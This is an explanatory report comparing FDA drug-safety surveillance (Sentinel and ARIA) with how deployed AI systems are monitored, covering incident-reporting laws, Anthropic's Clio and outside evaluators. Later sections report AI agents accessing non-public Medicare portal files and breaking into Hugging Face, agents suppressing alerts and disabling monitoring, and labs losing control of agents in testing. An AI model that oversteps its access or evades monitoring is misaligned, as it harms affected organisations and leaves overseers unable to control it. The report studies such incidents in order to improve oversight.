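The 2007 Act makes the FDA try the least burdensome source of evidence first. The agency can require a company to run an observational study only if reports of harm and ARIA will not be sufficient to assess a serious risk or look for an unexpected one. It can require a clinical trial only if an observational study would not be sufficient either. If ARIA is sufficient, the FDA plans to do the study itself, as it did for ustekinumab and serious infections. If Sentinel cannot detect a harm, the FDA may still require the company to study it.

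FDA staff identify which part of the study ARIA could not handle: the patients, the drug or its comparator, the harm, the other risk factors, or the analysis. They then choose the reason for the gap from a fixed list and explain it in a memo, which the agency publishes with the drug's approval documents.

Between 2016 and 2021, ARIA was insufficient for 165 of the 187 concerns that arose before a drug's approval, or 88%. It is probably unfair to compare this with ARIA's far better overall record, because staff generally record why ARIA is insufficient only when they are about to require a study, which mostly happens at approval. When a question comes up later and staff already know that claims data can't answer it, they may never record a finding.

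The FDA can also be wrong when it judges ARIA sufficient, because at approval nobody knows how many people will take the drug. For example, too few women used the Annovera contraceptive ring for ARIA to study it.

The Sentinel Initiative lists nine possible harms of the psoriasis drug brodalumab (Siliq) that the FDA assessed in 2017. Only three are among the 26 serious risks for which, according to the Sentinel Operations Center, the FDA had found ARIA sufficient by the end of 2024.

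| ARIA sufficient | ARIA not sufficient |
| --- | --- |
| Low white blood cell count, in hospital | Low white blood cell count, outside hospital |
| Heart attack and stroke | Fatal heart events |
| Serious infection | Opportunistic infection |
| | Cancer |
| | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour |
| | Harm to a pregnancy or fetus |

A patient who goes to the hospital with a dangerously low white cell count gets a diagnosis code. If a routine blood test finds a mildly low count, the insurer may receive a bill for the test but not the result.

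### What is missing?

The Sentinel Operations Center gives the causes of the findings from 2022 to 2024. Its counts leave out the many cases in which ARIA was found unable to search for unexpected harms in pregnancy.

| Cause | Safety concerns | Can the FDA fix it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing structured clinical data, such as test results | 60 | Yes, by adding large sets of linked medical records |
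| Codes that capture a condition badly or not at all | 43 | Often not |
| No validated algorithm | 25 | Often, with more research |
| Information recorded only in doctors' notes | 25 | Perhaps, with software that reads the notes |
| Too little observation time | 25 | Partly, by linking more records |
| Link to another data source unavailable | 21 | Sometimes, at considerable cost |
| Use of over-the-counter drugs not recorded | 9 | Unlikely |
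| Too few patients | 3 | No |
| Too little data from hospital stays | 2 | Not with claims alone |
| Standard tools unable to do the analysis | 1 | Yes, and the FDA has since added tools |

The counts add up to 214, but the FDA made only 134 findings of insufficiency in those years, including the pregnancy findings that the table omits. The average concern in the table therefore had at least 1.6 causes. Of the concerns where poor codes or a missing algorithm kept ARIA from identifying a harm, about half had another problem too, so validating 25 algorithms would make far fewer than 25 studies possible.

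Missing clinical data can prevent researchers from identifying a harm or adjusting for confounding. In 23 cases, ARIA could not identify the harm without laboratory results or vital signs such as blood pressure. In 30 cases, it lacked structured data on other risk factors, so researchers could not compare patients fairly.

The Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab (Leqembi) and donanemab (Kisunla) can cause swelling and small bleeds in the brain, which doctors find on scans. The FDA assessed both drugs for these harms, and neither is on the list of 26 sufficient risks. An insurer's records show that a patient had a brain scan but don't include the image or the radiologist's report.

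Some of the missing links are to records that few insurers would hold, such as dental records, patients' own accounts of their symptoms, and in-person assessments by a doctor.

All these counts come from questions the FDA thought to ask, usually about a serious risk that might justify a study by the company. They can't show how often Sentinel would miss a harm that nobody had considered. Milder harms are probably underrepresented too. The FDA assessed hair loss with Myfembree, a hormone treatment, but many people who lose hair never see a doctor about it, and those who do may not mention the drug.

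### How false cases hide a real harm

Sentinel can also miss a harm that is in the records if the algorithm that identifies it makes too many mistakes. Suppose a drug causes a harm in 3 of every 1,000 patients, compared with 1 in 1,000 on another drug. The algorithm catches half of the real cases (a sensitivity of 50%) and correctly clears 99.9% of the people without the harm (its specificity).

With 100,000 patients on each drug, the results would be:

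| | Study drug | Comparator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases | 300 | 100 |
| Real cases that the algorithm catches | 150 | 50 |
| Healthy patients it flags by mistake | 100 | 100 |
| Total cases in the study | 250 | 150 |

The true risk ratio is 3, but the study finds 250 ÷ 150, or about 1.7. In general, if p₁ and p₀ are the true risks, Se is the sensitivity and Sp is the specificity, the apparent ratio is

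[Se × p₁ + (1 − Sp)(1 − p₁)] ÷ [Se × p₀ + (1 − Sp)(1 − p₀)].

As in the earlier painkiller example, the false cases pull the ratio towards 1. Low sensitivity makes this worse because the algorithm finds fewer real cases to offset the false ones. If the algorithm caught every real case, the ratio would be 2.

Detecting a smaller apparent effect also takes many more patients. By the formula used earlier for planning a study, a study needs about 6,500 patients on each drug to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold risk if diagnoses are perfect, but about 30,000 with this algorithm. For a new drug, it could take years longer for that many patients to use it.

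The rarer the harm, the more the same algorithm hides it:

| True risks | Apparent ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 3 and 1 per 100 | 2.7 |
| 3 and 1 per 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 3 and 1 per 10,000 | 1.1 |

In the last case, a drug that triples the risk seems to raise it by only about 10%. Few researchers would act on a difference that small, since slight confounding could explain it.

This helps explain why the FDA wanted more than the existing algorithm for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the rare brain infection, even though the algorithm had a PPV of 90%. PML accounted for eight of the 18 infection concerns that ARIA could not assess between 2022 and 2024.

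These drugs treat multiple sclerosis, which also damages the brain, so doctors may suspect PML more often in these patients and enter its code while they investigate. Suppose an algorithm normally flags nine real cases for every false one. If false cases are 20 times as common among people with multiple sclerosis, only 9 of every 29 flagged patients would have PML. The factor of 20 is invented, but the FDA can't know the real one without testing the algorithm in these patients. PML is so rare and serious that reading the charts seems worth the effort.

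### Cancers that take years to appear

Too little observation time was a problem mainly for cancers, which can take many years to develop. A patient who changes insurer during those years usually disappears from the study.

Suppose 20% of an insurer's members leave each year. Of 100,000 people who start a drug, the insurer will still cover about 33,000 after five years and 11,000 after ten. If the drug causes one extra cancer per 1,000 people in the tenth year, there will be 100 extra cancers, but the insurer will have records of only about 11. Some people lose their insurance when they become too ill to work, so cancers could be more likely than other illnesses to go unrecorded.

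When a patient changes insurer, the new insurer may also have no record of an earlier ulcer, a cancer or years of treatment with another drug. Researchers can require a longer recorded history before patients enter a study, but this excludes everyone who joined their insurer recently.

The FDA does use ARIA for some cancers. It found the system sufficient to study lymphoma as a possible harm of three psoriasis drugs. For two of them it also assessed the broader category "malignancy", but that is not on the list of 26. Medullary thyroid cancer is even harder to study. Besides the long wait, the standard US diagnosis codes put all thyroid cancers under one code, so the FDA can't tell from a claim alone that a patient has the medullary type. It assessed this risk for Ozempic, Wegovy, Mounjaro and Zepbound, and none of the four is on the list.

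The published figures don't show clearly how large this gap is. The Sentinel Operations Center reports 20 concerns for which ARIA had too little time to observe the harm, which it says were largely cancers. But its breakdown by type of illness includes only four tumour concerns for the same years. The Sentinel Initiative publicly lists a cancer risk for nine drugs approved between 2022 and 2024. Some of the concerns may have been counted under a different year or category, but the breakdown by illness is a rough guide at best.

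Fixing this would require a way to recognise the same patient in different databases without revealing who they are, and agreements on who may use the combined records. The FDA considers this possible with enough money and collaboration. The Sentinel Innovation Center has tried one alternative, a health information exchange, which lets hospitals and clinics share a patient's records. The center worked with Oklahoma's exchange, which connects more than 4,000 providers and gives each patient a single identity across them. Researchers identified people with type 2 diabetes who had started either of two classes of drug. This falls far short of a cancer study, but it shows that a routine Sentinel analysis can work on records organised around patients instead of insurers.

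### Deaths outside hospital

If someone has a heart attack and dies at home, there may be no hospital bill. The insurer may know only that the person's coverage ended.

A study of hospital claims can miss a harm completely. Suppose 100 people on an old drug have heart attacks, of whom 30 die before reaching hospital and 70 are admitted. A new drug doubles the deaths before reaching hospital to 60 but leaves admissions at 70. Total heart attacks rise from 100 to 130, but the study would count 70 for each drug.

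For four safety concerns between 2022 and 2024, researchers needed information on the cause of death that ARIA did not have. Three of the four involved major heart problems, which researchers need data on deaths outside hospital to study.

Sentinel's 2024 link to the National Death Index, a federal collection of death records, raised the number of records with a cause of death from 4.2 million to about 82.4 million. The new total is about twice the number of people with a recorded death (41.3 million), presumably because a death certificate can list several causes.

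This is a large improvement for people covered by Medicare or Medicaid. It helps working-age people with private insurance less, since only part of their data is linked. Sentinel's data model can now store deaths that software finds in obituaries and on social media. Those sources could fill some of the gap, although obituaries often don't give the cause of death.

The link to death records came too late to affect most of the findings from these years, and the Sentinel Operations Center says only that it "may address" the problem. A study of fatal heart attacks that the FDA could not have run before the link would be better evidence that it helps.

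### Pregnancy

Harm to a pregnancy or fetus was the most common reason the FDA found ARIA insufficient between 2016 and 2021, and it appears in about two-thirds of the entries on the Sentinel Initiative's public list. The FDA often wants to look for any unexpected harm in pregnancy, not just a particular birth defect, and for years ARIA had no tool for doing that.

Sentinel has since added TreeScan methods for this purpose, and in 2024 it improved how they adjust for confounding. The FDA is still testing them. It has promised a framework by 30 September 2027 for deciding when to use health records and when to use pregnancy registries, which enrol women directly.

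Earlier versions of the tools also identified pregnancies only if they ended in a live birth, which can make a harmful drug look safe. Suppose a heart defect affects 20 of every 1,000 fetuses exposed to a drug and 10 of every 1,000 unexposed fetuses. If the drug also makes the defect more severe, 15 of the 20 affected pregnancies might end before birth, compared with 5 of the 10 in the unexposed group. Five affected babies are then born in each group, and a study of live births finds almost no difference.

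In 2023 and 2024, Sentinel updated its method to include stillbirths and some other pregnancy losses. Very early miscarriages will remain difficult to count, because a woman may miscarry before she sees a doctor about the pregnancy.

Sentinel can also miss harms to babies, because it can link a mother's records to her baby's only if the baby has its own insurance identifier. A baby who dies soon after birth may never get one, so the link could fail in some of the most serious cases.

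### Drugs and people that leave no bill

Insurers usually have no record of medicines that patients buy without a prescription. All nine concerns that involved over-the-counter drugs were about adjusting for other risk factors. In the invented study of painkillers and stomach bleeding, for example, some patients might also take aspirin or ibuprofen from a supermarket. If patients on one drug do this more than patients on the other, the comparison will be wrong, and better analysis of the claims won't correct it.

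A study that uses only claims can miss many cannabis users. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched diagnoses, laboratory tests and medication lists in linked records for people who might have used cannabis or related products, and found 45,329. Claims alone would have identified 14,587, or about a third, according to the Duke-Margolis slides. The project was also developing software to find more users in doctors' notes, so even the larger number is probably too low.

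People without health insurance are missing from the main database. If a drug affects them the same way it affects everyone else, leaving them out makes the study smaller without biasing its answer. But some harms depend on the care patients receive. A drug may be safe for people who have regular blood tests and dangerous for people who can't afford them. A study of insured patients would then underestimate the harm in the whole population.

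A hospital's electronic records can include uninsured patients, but they often show only that a doctor prescribed a drug. Without pharmacy claims, researchers may not know whether the patient bought it or received care elsewhere. This is one reason Sentinel's newer network links medical records to claims instead of using the records alone. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system*, the Innovation Center's plan for that work, proposed improving the data, extracting more information from them, and developing better methods for causal studies and for detecting new harms.

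### Can software find the harms in doctors' notes?

The largest published test of using computers to read clinical notes is MOSAIC-NLP, which ran from 2021 to 2024. It studied montelukast, an asthma drug whose label already warned of serious psychiatric effects. Doctors may not enter a code when a patient tells them about nightmares, agitation or suicidal thoughts, so claims are likely to miss many cases.

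The researchers used linked claims and medical records for about 109,000 asthma patients in 112 health systems. These patients had more than 17 million notes, or about 156 each. At one note a minute, a person working full time would need roughly 140 years to read them all.

People first marked where 4,200 notes mentioned relevant symptoms and other details. The team trained language-processing models on these notes and then ran the models on the full set. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that the models extracted most types of information with high precision, meaning that what they flagged was usually correct. Adding coded data from medical records to the claims moderately increased the share of patients with a recorded psychiatric event, and adding the notes increased it considerably.

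This is good evidence that claims miss many of these events, but weaker evidence that notes give a better estimate of the drug's effect. Doctors who know about the warning may ask montelukast patients about their mood more often than other patients. The notes would then contain more symptoms for people on montelukast even if the drug didn't cause them. The official summary gives no figure for the increase and no estimate of montelukast's effect, so it can't show whether notes give a better estimate.

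An approach that works well for one condition may work poorly for another. A project at Vanderbilt tested the same approach on suicide attempts and on unusual behaviour during sleep. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how accurate the flagged cases remain as the software catches more of the real ones. Out of a perfect score of 1, the approach scored about 0.77 for suicide attempts and 0.31 for sleep behaviour. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because a high score is harder to achieve for a rarer condition, but the sleep score is too low for researchers to rely on the software alone.

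Results were better for COVID-19 with symptoms. Researchers at Vanderbilt and Kaiser Permanente Washington tested an automated method that requires less manual work for each new illness. At one site, it found 88% of cases, and 85% of the cases it flagged were real. At the other, the figures were 98% and 89%. Preliminary results suggested that a model trained at one site might work at another with little loss of accuracy, so using it across a network would take much less work.

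The Innovation Center has also begun storing some of this information in a standard table, so that researchers don't have to process the notes again for every study. The table covers smoking, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, anaphylaxis, substance use and obesity.

### The pancreatitis study

The Innovation Center most fully overcame these limits in its study of acute pancreatitis in people taking SGLT2 inhibitors for type 2 diabetes, a question ARIA could not answer. With the linked records, the researchers could find cases using laboratory results and doctors' notes, and adjust for alcohol use, smoking and body weight, which are poorly recorded in claims. They used statistical methods to fill in missing values.

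Two analyses compared people starting an SGLT2 inhibitor with people starting a DPP-4 inhibitor. One counted every case during follow-up, including cases after patients had stopped the drug. The other counted only cases that occurred while patients were still taking it.

| Data source | SGLT2 inhibitors: patients (cases) | DPP-4 inhibitors: patients (cases) | Hazard ratio, all follow-up | Hazard ratio, while on the drug |
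| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthVerity | 30,174 (88) | 42,255 (148) | 0.92 (0.69–1.22) | 0.88 (0.58–1.34) |
| TriNetX | 11,943 (44) | 12,747 (94) | 0.71 (0.47–1.07) | 0.73 (0.34–1.56) |
| Combined | 42,117 (132) | 55,002 (242) | 0.85 (0.67–1.07) | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) |

The patient and case totals in the last row are sums of the two rows above, and the cases are from the whole follow-up. The researchers concluded that an increase in risk was unlikely, which seems right for a large increase. The first analysis is compatible with a rise of at most 7%, but counting cases long after patients have stopped a drug can dilute its effect. The second analysis fits the question better, but it includes only 148 cases, so it is compatible with a rise of up to 22%.

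Patients for this comparison were also easy to find, because type 2 diabetes is common and doctors prescribe both classes of drug widely. Even so, a network of more than 20 million people supplied fewer than 100,000 suitable patients. A study with 148 cases has an 80% chance of detecting a risk increase of about 60%. A newer drug might produce a tenth as many cases, and the risk would then have to rise more than fourfold for a study to have the same chance of detecting it. The Innovation Center acknowledges that the network's size still limits it to studying widely used drugs or common harms.

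Researchers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by using detailed records for a few patients to correct a larger claims study. A test at Kaiser Permanente Washington compared arterial blood clots in patients hospitalized with COVID-19 or influenza. The claims data covered 912 patients, but only 359 had a recent record of body mass index. The COVID-19 patients tended to be heavier, even after the researchers adjusted for everything in the claims.

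The team statistically reweighted the patients whose body weight was recorded so that together they represented the whole group. The hazard ratio rose from 1.35 (0.91–2.02) to 1.45 (0.93–2.25), so the missing measurements had made little difference to the estimate. Both intervals were too wide to show whether COVID-19 carried the higher risk.

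## How are deployed AI systems monitored now?

AI companies do most of the monitoring of their own systems. They use software to scan customers' conversations and the logs of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as searching websites or writing code. The companies largely decide what to publish. Everyone else learns of harms from news stories, lawsuits and the incident reports that a few laws now require. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies.

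### Incident databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Most entries are based on press coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both have the weaknesses of passive reporting, including that they don't count how many people use each AI system. They also depend on journalists, while many drug reports come from a doctor who has examined the patient.

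### Who must report, and how soon?

California's reporting law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of "frontier" models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, starts a year later. It gives developers much less time to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

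The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems will have little practical effect until those rules apply.

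| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
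| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The national authority where the incident happened | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the widest disruptions | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

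An incident report in California or New York can be short. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file one, according to IRMI's account of the New York law.

The California law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and a person dies or is injured;
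- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot slightly raised the risk of suicide among millions of users, the deaths would occur one at a time, and the developer would probably not have to report any of them.

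The EU's definition is broader and includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system caused it indirectly. But suppliers of high-risk systems have to report only after they have established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, which may be impossible with a single case. The Act also requires these suppliers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. This "post-market monitoring" is the closest any of the three laws comes to active surveillance, although the suppliers do it themselves and most ordinary chatbot use falls outside the high-risk category.

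Little of what companies report will become public, because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary of the reports each year, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes. Large developers also send the Office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

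### The Medicare portal

All these deadlines run from the moment a company learns of an incident, and that can be long after it happened. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) carried the prime minister's announcement three months later. Documents tabled in parliament fill in the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives in Australian time:

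| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff read the email | 84 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The delay drew more criticism than the impact did. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's own systems had also missed the breach. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might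 have gone unnoticed without the company's email.

Under New York's 72-hour limit, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks sooner but still 57 days after the breach. Faster detection would therefore have saved more time in this case than a stricter deadline. Neither American law would clearly have required a report anyway, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

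OpenAI found the breach only because it searched old records. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then began reviewing what its other agents had done. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI models flag suspicious activity and people examine it. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations. Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site.

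Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models as they work during training, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unintended ways. The company had reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. This is a large improvement, though we can't tell from one case how many others the alarm misses. California's attorney general has pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that some internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

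It is also unclear how soon OpenAI would disclose another incident. Kwon said the company would notify those affected even before it fully understood what had happened. The Straits Times article *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reported that nine days later a colleague, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI notifies them once it is "confident" it has identified an incident. Lehane gave no deadline. OpenAI says it would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering.

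### How Anthropic summarises conversations

The Medicare agent was an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating. Monitoring the public's use of a chatbot poses a different problem, because conversations are private and far too numerous for staff to read. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, uses language models to turn a large sample of conversations into a map of topics (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use*, 2024).

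Suppose a woman in Leeds asks the chatbot to help her write to her landlord about mould. Clio would process her conversation as follows:

1. A model writes a short summary, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Here it might be "the user wants help complaining to a landlord about damp".
2. Another program converts the summary into a list of numbers, chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
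3. A standard method called k-means sorts the lists into k groups. It starts with k central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and gives the group a title and description, such as "Help with housing disputes".
5. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details.
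6. A model arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

An analyst can therefore learn that housing disputes are a common topic without reading the woman's message. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Accuracy may well be lower on real conversations, which are messier.

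With Clio, analysts don't need to know in advance what they are looking for. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that had written similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although any one of their conversations might have looked harmless.

Clio's privacy rules make rare harms hard to see. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations in a sample of a million, there would be ten such conversations. With a minimum of 50 accounts per group (an invented figure), those ten could not form their own group. They would most likely be lost in a large group about health.

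Clio also analyzes only conversations. If someone follows a chatbot's bad advice and goes to hospital, the chatbot's records won't include the hospital visit unless the person comes back and mentions it.

### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI has gone further in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the share of users who show signs of particular kinds of distress in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

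| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

(For suicide, the share of messages also includes implicit signs.)

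OpenAI defined these signs with advice from clinicians, then estimated how often they appeared in real ChatGPT traffic. It said these initial estimates could change materially, and warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers.

The warning is justified. Suppose 0.03% of users really show signs of psychosis, and the software detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would then flag

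0.8 × 0.03% + 0.05% × 99.97% ≈ 0.07%

of users, the same share that OpenAI reported, and about two-thirds of them would be false alarms. The software could equally miss people who hide their distress, which would make the true share higher. OpenAI did not publish the error rates that would let outsiders correct the estimate in either direction.

Even perfectly accurate figures could not show whether ChatGPT harms people, because OpenAI gave no comparable rate for similar people who don't use it, or for the same users before they started. If 0.15% of users and 0.05% of non-users showed signs of suicidal planning in a week, the chatbot might be tripling the risk. But the same difference could appear because people in distress might be more likely to turn to a chatbot, which might even help some of these people. That would be the same kind of confounding as with painkillers and ulcers.

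The estimates still show that enough users are vulnerable for a small change in the chatbot's behaviour to matter, and repeated measurements could reveal a sudden rise. They don't cover what happened to those users afterwards, but some of that information is emerging in court. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over alleged harms to chatbot users, including suicides, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Lawsuits can establish what happened to particular people, but not how often chatbot users are harmed.

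### Letting outsiders in

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model for a short time or reviewed what a company had written about it. In May 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic relied on a survey about model use, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk.

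After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site at OpenAI. They had six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

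In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. The choice was awkward because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

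The arrangement with METR is stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that they can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that some others need Anthropic's permission to publish.

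OpenAI announced four narrower assessments on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, to study whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
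- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

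OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. But the criticism seems fair for now, because employees can normally talk to colleagues without their employer's approval.

The access is voluntary at both companies. On the same day that OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued it over how it develops and tests its models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI told the attorney general of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

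OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. None of the four will examine whether ChatGPT users become ill more often than non-users. METR's access at Anthropic may include some data on customers' conversations, but its announced task is to assess the company's models, incidents and safety practices. Neither company has announced a way for outsiders to link chatbot use to what later happens to users.

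## What would carry over from Sentinel to AI?

Sentinel's statistical methods would carry over to AI fairly well, since a propensity score or a sequential test works for any exposure and any harm that researchers can count. The bigger obstacle is linking the data. When an insurer pays for a painkiller and later for a hospital stay, its records connect the two. A developer's logs show who used a chatbot and an insurer's bills show who went to hospital, but almost nobody can connect them.

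| Part of Sentinel | Closest counterpart in AI | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of people exposed | Developers' usage logs | Yes, but mostly inside the companies |
| Comparison group | Users of other chatbots or earlier versions | Not yet, but feasible |
| Recorded outcome | Hospital bills and death records | Yes for some health harms; many other harms leave no record |
| Shared format | Agreed measures for AI used in hospitals | Only in medicine; feasible elsewhere |
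| Programs sent to data that stay put | Encrypted matching of developers' and insurers' records | Not yet; feasible but harder than in Sentinel |
| Operator independent of the seller | Outside evaluators whom developers choose to admit | Partly |
| Legal trigger for a study | The FDA's power over medical devices | Only for medical devices; little legal basis for ordinary chatbots |

### Who used it, and how much?

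A developer's logs show how many accounts it has and how often each is active, which is more than the FDA can learn from drug reports. But the logs leave out everyone who doesn't use the product. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. They cite a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, leaving many non-users for comparison, but they found no nationally representative survey that links AI use to health.

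Some use is also missing from the logs, because anyone can download an "open-weight" model and run it on their own hardware. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that collecting usage data from many small operators would be difficult.

A prescription also has a dose, whereas two people with the same chatbot subscription might use it for one recipe a week or for five hours of conversation a night. Parikh and colleagues propose recording which systems people use, how often, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them.

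AI monitoring can count conversations instead of people. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of counting how many conversations each year involve a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and an AI system that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. A developer could estimate this number from its logs alone. It would show how often the chatbot responds badly, but not how many people come to harm.

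### Ten million users and a doubled risk

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot, and a new model doubles their risk of a psychiatric emergency that normally affects 1 in 100,000 people a month. If researchers could link every user to medical records, they would find 200 cases a month instead of the expected 100. The table compares this with linking fewer users and with a reporting channel that receives 1% of cases.

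| Source | Expected cases | Actual cases | Chance of at least this many if the model is harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linked records, all users | 100 | 200 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| Linked records, a random tenth of users | 10 | 20 | About 1 in 290 |
| Reports of 1% of cases | 1 | 2 | About 1 in 4 |

Two reports are too few to draw a conclusion from. With one test at the 5% significance level, the reporting channel would need about ten months of data for an 84% chance of detecting the problem. By then the model would have caused about 1,000 emergencies. Linked records for a tenth of the users would give the same chance after one month.

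Even the ten-month figure assumes that the share of cases reported stays at 1%, which is unlikely once a product is in the news.

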